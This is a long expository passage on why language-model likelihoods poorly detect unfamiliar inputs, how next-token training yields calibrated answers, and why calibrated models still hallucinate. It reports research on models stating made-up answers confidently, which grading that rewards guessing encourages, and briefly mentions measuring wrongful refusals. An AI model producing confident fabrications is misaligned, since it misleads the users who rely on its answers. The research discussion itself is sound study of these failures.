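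Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express the problem as an equation. If new data come from a source Q, the average log-likelihood that a model P gives them is

E_Q[log P(x)] = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

The divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P describes Q and is zero when the two are identical. H(Q) is the entropy of the new data. Only the divergence reflects familiarity, but low entropy also raises the likelihood. If someone replaces the biased coin with a two-headed one, the divergence is 0.152 bits per toss and the entropy is zero, for a total surprise of 0.152 bits. The original coin has a divergence of zero and an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the two-headed coin looks more familiar than the original when judged by likelihood.

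### Whether the models are also wrong

The coin analogy is imperfect because a real coin can produce 100 heads, whereas a collection of animals and vehicles would hardly ever produce a house number. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 should give house numbers a probability close to zero, however simple the images are. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, therefore blame errors in the models' estimates. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause, since the divergence would be infinite if the model were perfect and the two kinds of data did not overlap.

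*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), however, found that a generalised typical-set test worked well in the settings where likelihood had failed, and concluded that those failures don't by themselves prove that a model is miscalibrated. The two explanations are compatible, because a model may give house numbers far more probability than it should, and their simplicity may then raise that probability above that of the photographs.

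A model's design also affects how it scores unfamiliar inputs. Glow and similar models transform a simple distribution, usually a single Gaussian, into the distribution of the data. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained Glow on pictures of trousers and trainers, using either one Gaussian or a mixture of two. Average surprise on handwritten digits was 1,372 with the single Gaussian and 2,680 with the mixture. Both versions were trained to maximise likelihood, so the objective alone did not determine how the model scored unfamiliar images. However, the mixture version also had extra information, because the researchers assigned each kind of clothing to its own component before training.

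### Correcting the score

Serrà and colleagues corrected for simplicity by subtracting the compressed size of the input:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here p(x) is the likelihood and L(x) is the compressed size, with both terms in bits per dimension. A high S means that the trained model describes the input worse than a general-purpose compressor does, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar. For the coin, a simple compressor could record the number of heads, which takes log₂ 101 or about 6.7 bits, and then record which tosses were tails. The totals for 100 tosses are:

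| Sequence | Surprise (bits) | Compressed size (bits) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 15.2 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| 90 heads, 10 tails | 46.9 | 50.6 | −3.7 |

The corrected score flags the run of heads. It also raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for telling house numbers apart from CIFAR-10 photographs. The gain was much smaller when the unfamiliar images were about as complex as the familiar ones. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from other categories, the AUROC of PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

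In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues instead tested whether inputs belong to the typical set. For a batch of M inputs, they computed

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the model's entropy, estimated by the average surprise on the training data. They flagged a batch if ε̂ exceeded a threshold set from held-out familiar images. Unlike a plain likelihood alarm, this test also responds to inputs that are too probable. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of familiar batches.

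The test needs batches, which is a serious limitation for a system that has to judge each input as it arrives. It also fails when unfamiliar inputs have the usual average surprise. A coin that gives 90 heads followed by 10 tails would pass, despite the obvious pattern. Similarly, for a Glow model trained on celebrity photographs, the average surprise at CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average surprise at new celebrity photographs was. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the new celebrity photographs.

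Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the problem to background content. In pictures of clothes and digits, the likelihood depended mostly on how many pixels were black. They therefore trained a second, "background" model on copies of the training data in which they had replaced some of the values at random, usually 10% to 20%. This damages the specific content but leaves the general statistics largely intact. They scored each input by

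LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the original model and p₀ is the background model. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input. Black pixels contribute about equally to both terms and cancel out, leaving the content that only the original model has learned. The AUROC for detecting digits with a clothing model rose from 0.089 to 0.994.

Ren and colleagues' main application was identifying bacteria from DNA, where samples often contain species that science has not yet catalogued. They trained a network to predict the next DNA letter in sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, then tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood distinguished new classes from old with an AUROC of only 0.626, because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies among bacteria but doesn't identify a class. The likelihood ratio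 raised the AUROC to 0.755, better than any of the classifier-based methods they tried, but it still ranks about one in four pairs of new and old sequences in the wrong order. They also tuned the background model using other unfamiliar bacteria, discovered between 2011 and 2016.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's equation helps explain why ratios work. If R is the reference model, the average log-ratio for data from Q is KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P), because the entropy of the new data cancels. The complexity correction works for the same reason, since a compressor can be treated as a model that assigns an input x the probability 2^(−L(x)).

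Every correction relies on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs are like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that without such an assumption, no method can guarantee better results than chance. Intuitively, any useful detector has to classify some inputs as familiar, and the unfamiliar data might consist entirely of such inputs.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) add in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that for continuous data, density depends on the choice of units and coordinates. Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1 metre. Every tile has the same density if we measure by side length, but if we measure the same tiles by area, small ones have a higher density than large ones. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point the same density, so that neither a likelihood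 threshold nor a typicality test can detect anything. This objection doesn't apply to the probability of a sequence of tokens, because renaming discrete items leaves their probabilities unchanged. The effects of simplicity and background content do carry over to text.

### Probability and familiarity in text

A page that repeats one sentence is the text equivalent of 100 heads. After a few repetitions, a language model can predict almost every token, and if each gets a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1.01. It would be strange for a user to send such a page, but an alarm for high perplexity would not go off. The same is true of boilerplate such as copyright notices, which a model can predict easily wherever they appear.

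False statements can also have a low perplexity, because most of the tokens in a sentence carry grammar and style. If 19 tokens in a 20-token sentence each get a probability of 1/2 and one wrong date gets 1/1000, the sentence's perplexity is about 2.7. A true but oddly worded sentence whose tokens all get 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. And if the model never learned the right date, the wrong one may not be surprising. This helps explain why Chen's Classical Chinese model gave invented history a lower perplexity than ordinary prompts.

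Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, showed how badly plain likelihood can do on text. They repeated Uppaal and colleagues' newsgroup test with Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Against SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, the AUROC was 0.008, which means the ranking was almost perfectly backwards. The newsgroup messages are much longer, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Reversing the score would not work in general, since full-length film reviews gave an AUROC of 0.755 in the expected direction. Perplexity avoids the error caused by length because it averages over tokens, but it doesn't avoid the errors caused by repetition or boilerplate.

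Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' remedy was to fine-tune the model on the familiar texts and compare it with the base model:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The base model plays the part of the background model. Both versions find a short or repetitive text easy, so those effects largely cancel out. What remains is how much fine-tuning helped with this text in particular, and a high S means that it helped little. Results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

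| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Plain likelihood (AUROC) | Ratio (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | Film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup messages | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its range | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio did worse on spam because it depends on unfamiliar texts being normal language, which the base model predicts well. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters, and both models give such words low probability.

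The ratio also had difficulty with short questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tried to detect general-knowledge questions using MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics. The ratio for the question alone often did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.214 on one set, so they had MetaMath answer first and included the answer in the comparison. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath calculated percentages of states and answered 30. Scoring the answer given the question raised the AUROC on that set to 0.739. With a model fine-tuned on law, however, the same score did worse than chance and the ratio for the answer alone worked much better, so it is hard to know in advance which version to use.

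As in Uppaal and colleagues' experiment, "familiar" means similar to a chosen set of texts, here the fine-tuning data. Using the ratio to detect texts unlike the base model's own training data would require a reference model with even broader knowledge.

### Detectors for language models in 2026

Recent detectors for language models rely less on probabilities and more on features. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained to summarise BBC news articles on other material, including CNN articles, Reddit posts and chat conversations. Using the perplexity of the model's summaries to detect unfamiliar material gave an average AUROC of 0.64. For CNN articles it was 0.42, worse than chance. Earlier researchers had noticed that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responds to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is useless as a summary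 but probably easy to predict.

A common alternative is to average the feature vectors of all the tokens and take the Mahalanobis distance of the result. Hofmann and colleagues point out that averaging can hide an anomaly. For example, if each familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has one at (1, −1) and one at (−1, 1), both kinds average to (0, 0). Their method, AP-OOD, learns how much weight to give each token. It reached an average AUROC of 0.96 using features from the summaries and 0.99 using features from the input texts.

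The results were much weaker for translation from English to French. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, AP-OOD still accepted 70% of unfamiliar ones, while the best earlier method accepted 77%.

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a typical set to detecting harmful prompts. When embedding models turned 10,000 safe texts into vectors, the vectors formed a thin shell around their average, much like the samples around the plain grey image. The paper's detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It checks where a new text lies relative to its nearest neighbours in three embedding models, and flags the text if the pattern is unusual for safe prompts. At a threshold that caught 95% of the texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2%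 for the best competing method.

That comparison probably overstates how well T3 detects harm. The safe examples were instructions and questions for an AI assistant, so a detector could do well just by distinguishing their writing style from that of tweets. On OR-Bench, a better test that measures how often a system refuses harmless requests, T3 reduced wrongful refusals by 75% compared with traditional methods. But T3 only detects whether a prompt differs from the safe prompts its designers chose, not whether it differs from what the language model it protects has learned.

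## Why next-token training tends to give calibrated answers

The probability of a whole text is a poor guide to whether the text is unfamiliar. But a language model also assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and these could show which answers to distrust. This depends on the second premise of the argument for "yes", that the log loss makes a model's probabilities calibrated. The evidence for this premise is good for base models. Even so, calibrated probabilities reveal less about unfamiliar cases than one might expect, and a model that has them will still make things up.

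### Why the log loss rewards honesty

Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the questions that a model can't tell apart, and that the model gives "yes" a probability of q. Its expected loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. For any true probability p, the slope of the expected loss is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. This is what makes the log loss a proper loss.

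Unlike next-token training, rewarding right answers does not encourage calibrated probabilities. Suppose "yes" is right 60% of the time, and the model answers "yes" with probability q and "no" otherwise. If it earns one point for each right answer, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). Setting q to 0.6 earns 0.52 points on average, but always answering "yes" earns 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes q towards 1.

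The standard classification loss is also a log loss, so it is as proper as the next-token loss. Yet image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) attribute the difference to training habits. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it starts to rise, whereas developers of classifiers care more about accuracy and often continue training while the held-out loss gets worse. If this is right, calibration comes from minimising a proper loss carefully, whether the model predicts text or labels.

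### From tokens to answers

The next-token loss scores tokens, but users care about answers, which can be worded in several ways. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each string has its own probability, and none of these is the model's confidence that the capital is Paris.

Nakkiran and colleagues get around this by sampling. They put the same question to the model many times, group the answers by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, ten mean Lyon and five mean Marseille, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. In symbols, a function B sorts each answer z to a question x into a group, and group k has the probability

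π_x(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B(x, z) = k

The confidence c(x) is the largest of these probabilities. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if the largest group is correct on a fraction c of the questions where the model's confidence is c.

Pretraining never scores these groups, so it is surprising that it should calibrate them. To see how it could, take a model that is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them. Multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by 6/7, and that of every other answer by 4/3. The confidence falls to 60%, and the proportions within the largest group and among the remaining answers stay the same. On 60% of the questions the right answer has become less probable, which raises the loss by log(7/6), or about 0.154 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). On the other 40% the loss falls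 by log(4/3), or about 0.288 nats. The average change per question is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023 nats

A miscalibrated model thus leaves a simple improvement unused, and training that lowers the loss should find it.

The general version allows any adjustment that depends only on the model's confidence:

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) · e^τ(c(x)) for answers in the largest group

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) for all other answers

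Here τ is any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. In the example, τ(0.7) is log(9/14), or about −0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no choice of τ lowers its expected loss on the same distribution of questions.

With no adjustment, the slope of the loss with respect to τ(c) is the confidence c minus the model's accuracy on the questions it answers with that confidence. In the example the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a small reduction in τ lowers the loss. If confidence matches accuracy at every level, all the slopes are zero, and because the loss is convex in τ, no adjustment of any size can lower it. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if adjustments of this kind can barely reduce its loss.

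### What is proved and what is assumed

The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping answers, even an arbitrary one such as grouping by the fifth letter. The argument needs two more steps to show that training produces a model with nothing left to gain and to explain why answers grouped by meaning should be well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and others gives this some support by showing that if small networks can express a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves none of those adjustments useful. Real training may not reach that minimum, but the assumption is fairly modest, since a model can satisfy it without being the best possible predictor.

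The remaining step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can make Paris less likely as an answer only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. Let g be the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if the model writes a particular token next. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by an amount proportional to

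1 − g + g · e^τ(c(x))

To apply this, the model needs g for each candidate token. It also needs its overall confidence c(x) before it writes anything, because c(x) determines τ. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from these quantities, but they didn't prove that training will learn the adjustment.

To be calibrated, the model must therefore be able to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right. This is a reason to expect calibration in base models that answer immediately, but not in models trained on a reward, which is not a proper loss, or in models that reason at length and can't foresee what answer they will reach.

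### Tests on real models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions, covering school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and obscure facts chosen to be hard for language models (SimpleQA). Each prompt included five worked examples. The models answered each question 50 times, in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after writing out their reasoning. Another language model grouped the sentence answers and all answers to the factual questions.

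Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The theory predicts this, since a weak model can still accurately estimate how often it is right. Many post-trained models were overconfident, although a version of Mistral 7B with only supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the log loss, was better calibrated than one that also had preference optimisation.

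Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Different chains of reasoning usually led to the right answer more often than to any other single answer, but many led to wrong ones. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter among wrong answers, the model's confidence in the most common answer is 60%. If that happens on question after question, the most common answer is right nearly every time. The same models were calibrated on the same kind of problem when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself was not the cause.

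To test the condition more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small adapter (a LoRA, which adds a limited number of trainable parameters to a model) to predict the spread of the model's own final answers from the question alone. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with all three answer styles on GSM8K. Where the adapter predicted the spread well, the base model was well calibrated. Where it predicted badly, as in all the cases with written reasoning, calibration was worse. Immediate answers generally did well on both measures, but when the smallest model answered in sentences, its adapter predicted the spread poorly and the model was poorly calibrated. That exception fits the theory, but the test covers only 15 combinations from one family of models on one set of questions. It shows that the two failures occur together, but not whether one causes the other.

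### Earlier work on multiple choice

The idea that base models are calibrated predates this explanation. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on questions with lettered options. They measured the probability the models gave each letter, so a single token stood for a whole answer. The large models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with size, but it did not in the later study, which measured the spread of sampled answers to open questions.

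This success depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt didn't fix this. Comparing concrete answers is apparently easier for a model than recognising that all of them are wrong, which is closer to noticing that something is amiss.

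Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer a question, then showed them their answer and asked whether it was "True" or "False". Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On tasks with short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped. These attempts give the model some of the information that Nakkiran and colleagues later obtained by counting samples.

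### What calibration leaves out

Calibration compares averages, so a model that gets 60% of its answers right can be calibrated by always stating 60% confidence, without noticing which questions are unfamiliar. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that if a formal definition of calibration compares averages within groups of statements, and all statements are in one group, a model can likewise pass by giving every statement the same probability.

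However, the log loss is lower when a model tells questions apart. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and the two kinds are equally common. If it always states 60% confidence, its average loss is 0.673 nats per question. If it states 90% for the easy ones and 30% for the hard ones, its average loss is 0.468, a reduction about nine times as large as the one from correcting 70% to 60%. Training therefore strongly favors telling easy questions from hard ones if the model can find a difference between them, but the calibration theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

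A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a model is 70% confident on each of 1,000 questions, 50 of which are about people who don't exist. If it gets 700 of the other 950 right and all 50 of those wrong, it is still perfectly calibrated on the whole set. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, to be calibrated on several kinds of question at once, a model has to predict the spread of its answers, as before, and also identify which kind of question it is facing. For unfamiliar questions this is circular, because the model would need to recognise them as unfamiliar before its confidence on them could be trusted.

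The guarantee also depends on the data. The loss is an average over the training distribution, so if a situation never occurs there, a model can be badly overconfident in it without raising the loss. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues strictly covers only questions from the distribution the model was trained on. They suppose that pretraining data are broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on each of the four test sets. They would not expect this for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but in their tests the model could see the possible answers.

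Another experiment by Kadavath and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of what happens outside the training distribution. They added an output to a model and trained that output to predict the probability that the model would answer a question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, marked them right or wrong, and trained on these labels, again with the log loss. P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions for the larger models, but its calibration was often poor on other kinds of task, usually because the predicted probabilities were too low. The table gives the AUROC for separating tasks that the 52-billion-parameter model could mostly do from those it mostly couldn't.

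| Test questions | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On story completion, the version trained on trivia gave low scores to almost all passages, including those the model could complete. Training on more kinds of task helped even on GSM8K, which was in neither training set, though it turned underconfidence into overconfidence there. The loss was the same in both columns, so the improvement came from the data. P(IK) is an added predictor, so these results don't directly test a base model's own probabilities, but they show that a network trained with a proper loss can have excellent calibration on familiar questions and poor calibration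 on others.

### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Even an honest model will produce falsehoods on familiar kinds of question. Researchers call the plausible ones hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that base models would hallucinate even if their training data contained no errors. This is because a model imitating text has to produce the kinds of statements it has seen, including some whose truth it has no way of knowing.

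They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write err for the probability that the model generates an error. They then turn the model into a classifier. Given an even mixture of valid training texts and random errors, the classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of texts that this "Is-It-Valid" classifier gets wrong, then

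err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

If a person doesn't appear in the training data, the model can't distinguish their birthday from the 364 wrong dates. The classifier does about as badly as guessing, so err_iiv is close to 1/2. The second term is small because wrong dates far outnumber valid responses, so the model's error rate is close to 1.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. It is also the size of the slope of the loss when one scales the probabilities of those texts up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so pretraining should make δ small for much the same reason that it should remove the gap between 70% and 60%. But a small δ does not make a model good. Kalai and colleagues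 point out that a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing about language.

A second theorem predicts the error rate from the training data. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. Let sr be the singleton rate, the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

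err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate matters because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds that a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of birthday examples concern people mentioned once, about 20% of further examples would concern people the model has never come across.

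The guarantee is weaker for small collections of facts. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. For large collections, the bound is nearly the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly higher than the singleton rate.

The theorem assumes that the training data are free of errors, that users ask each question as often as it occurs in the data, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that each right answer is random and independent of the others. The last assumption matters most. It holds for birthdays but not for arithmetic or grammar, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to cases it has never seen.

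Adding "I don't know" to the training texts doesn't remove the problem. A calibrated base model produces the phrase about as often as it appears in those texts. The writers used it when they didn't know a fact themselves, which doesn't indicate whether the model knows it.

### Whether the falsehoods are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues limit their conclusion to base models. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense because its output doesn't resemble the training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, also states that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

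A later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), concludes that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated. Calibration here means how closely a model's output matches the distribution of text. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure departs from that distribution, but it can still be right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

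Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after pretraining largely because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is three points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. In the *Nature* version, they tried such rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed improved the scores. Under ordinary grading, the same method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, which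 gives developers a reason not to use it.

The role of calibration in the argument is open to dispute. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, although the title of an earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggests that it could be. *Innovation* defines a model's innovation rate as its probability of generating a statement absent from its training data. Under the assumptions of the 2023 paper, a calibrated model that has missed many facts must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data can't eliminate the hallucinations while the model still innovates.

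This result makes the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned arithmetic can do much better than that on an unseen sum. Das and Srivastava's conclusion, like the original one, is therefore strongest for arbitrary facts. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues more broadly that hallucination is a by-product of generalising, since any system that goes beyond its examples in an open-ended world will sometimes be wrong, however reasonable its guesses.

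Miao and Kearns tested the predicted relationship in controlled simulations. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This supports the claim that calibration can conflict with avoiding falsehoods. It also fits Das and Srivastava's account, since extra weight on known statements probably leaves less probability for new ones.

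A forum post, *Paper close reading*, doubts that arbitrary facts are the main cause of hallucination in practice. It suggests a simpler cause: in ordinary text, "The birthday of X is" is nearly always followed by a date and hardly ever by "I don't know". The post also asks why, if benchmarks reward guessing, the leading companies' models hallucinate less than they used to even though their benchmark scores have risen. This is a fair objection to the claim about grading, though developers may also have trained their models to abstain.

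### False answers and honest probabilities

Kalai and colleagues open their 2025 paper by asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. *Paper close reading* repeated the question with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 replied that they didn't know. DeepSeek's newer model again gave dates, but said it didn't know once the prompt explicitly offered that option.

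The differences among the three dates suggest that the model was uncertain. A calibrated base model with no information about a birthday would give each date a probability of about 1/365. Any date it wrote would almost certainly be wrong, but its probabilities would correctly reflect its lack of information. Someone who sampled 50 answers would see many different dates and could conclude that the model didn't know the birthday, whereas a single answer would show only a confidently stated date. A model can therefore hallucinate even when it has an internal signal of uncertainty, because ordinary text generation discards that signal by picking one answer.

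A model's answers should also vary when the question is about pure chance, such as a coin toss, so variation in its answers doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

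## Telling missing knowledge from chance

The third premise, that honest probabilities reveal unfamiliar cases, depends on distinguishing missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) from chance (aleatoric uncertainty). Calibration doesn't distinguish them, because both can lead to the same probability.

### What a single toss leaves out

Suppose every coin in bag A is fair, while in bag B half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, but they all look the same. A model trained on one toss of each coin should predict a 50% chance of heads for both bags. Nobody could do better for a coin from bag A, but someone who knew which kind of coin they had from bag B could predict every toss.

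Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, split the expected loss on a question into two parts:

−Σ_y p*(y) log p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

Here p*(y) is the true probability of answer y and p(y) is the model's. The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the divergence KL(p*‖p) is the epistemic uncertainty. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's equation splits the likelihood of whole inputs in the same way. A coin from bag A has an entropy of 1 bit and a divergence of zero, while a coin from bag B has an entropy of zero and a divergence of 1 bit, so the loss is 1 bit for both. A different loss wouldn't tell them apart either, because single tosses from the two bags produce the same data.

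Tomov and colleagues also proved that no score calculated only from a model's answer probabilities can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a question has K possible answers. If the true probabilities equal the model's, the divergence between them is zero. If instead the right answer is always the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score calculated only from them is too.

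Methods that measure the spread of a model's answers still do well in many tests, because most test questions have only one right answer. For these questions, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and a wide spread means the right answer has a low probability. But a question about which drug to take for type 2 diabetes has several reasonable answers, so a wide spread would be misleading.

Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several right answers and estimated the true probabilities from how often the facts occur together in text. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. On these questions, existing methods did little better than chance at detecting epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing knowledge. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each model is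 certain of a different answer, and all those answers are equally likely. The models then disagree as much as possible, but the average of their predictions is exactly right.

In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), questions with several right answers raised the uncertainty scores of Gemma 3 12B's correct responses, which made those responses harder to tell from wrong ones. When a question could be read in more than one way, the model often settled on one reading and answered consistently, so its scores were too low. For some models, uncertainty stated in words was a better sign of this ambiguity.

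### What a second toss adds

A second toss of each coin distinguishes the bags:

| Result of two tosses | Bag A (fair coins) | Bag B (fixed coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two tails | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the tosses were unrelated, the probability of two heads would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The excess over 0.25 measures ignorance, because it equals the variance of the true probability of heads among coins that the model can't tell apart. The excess is zero for bag A and 0.25 for bag B. It is only 0.01 for a bag in which half the coins land heads 40% of the time and half 60%.

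Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Each training example has an input x and two independent answers, y₁ and y₂. The model predicts y₁ from x, then y₂ from x and y₁, with the usual log loss:

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁)

They call the use of y₁ "cheating", by analogy with a student who copies a neighbour's answer. Seeing one toss of a fair coin doesn't help to predict the next, but seeing one toss of a fixed coin settles it. Once trained, the model no longer needs real second answers. It scores an answer y from the question alone, then scores y again as if someone else had already given that answer:

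V(y | x) = p(y | x) · [p(y | x, y) − p(y | x)]

For heads, a fair coin gives V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and a fixed coin gives V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

A second-order calibrated model is calibrated in the ordinary sense and also correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary among inputs it treats alike. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is second-order calibrated if and only if it is calibrated at predicting pairs of answers. The log loss is proper for pairs as well as for single answers, so training on pairs pushes a model towards second-order calibration.

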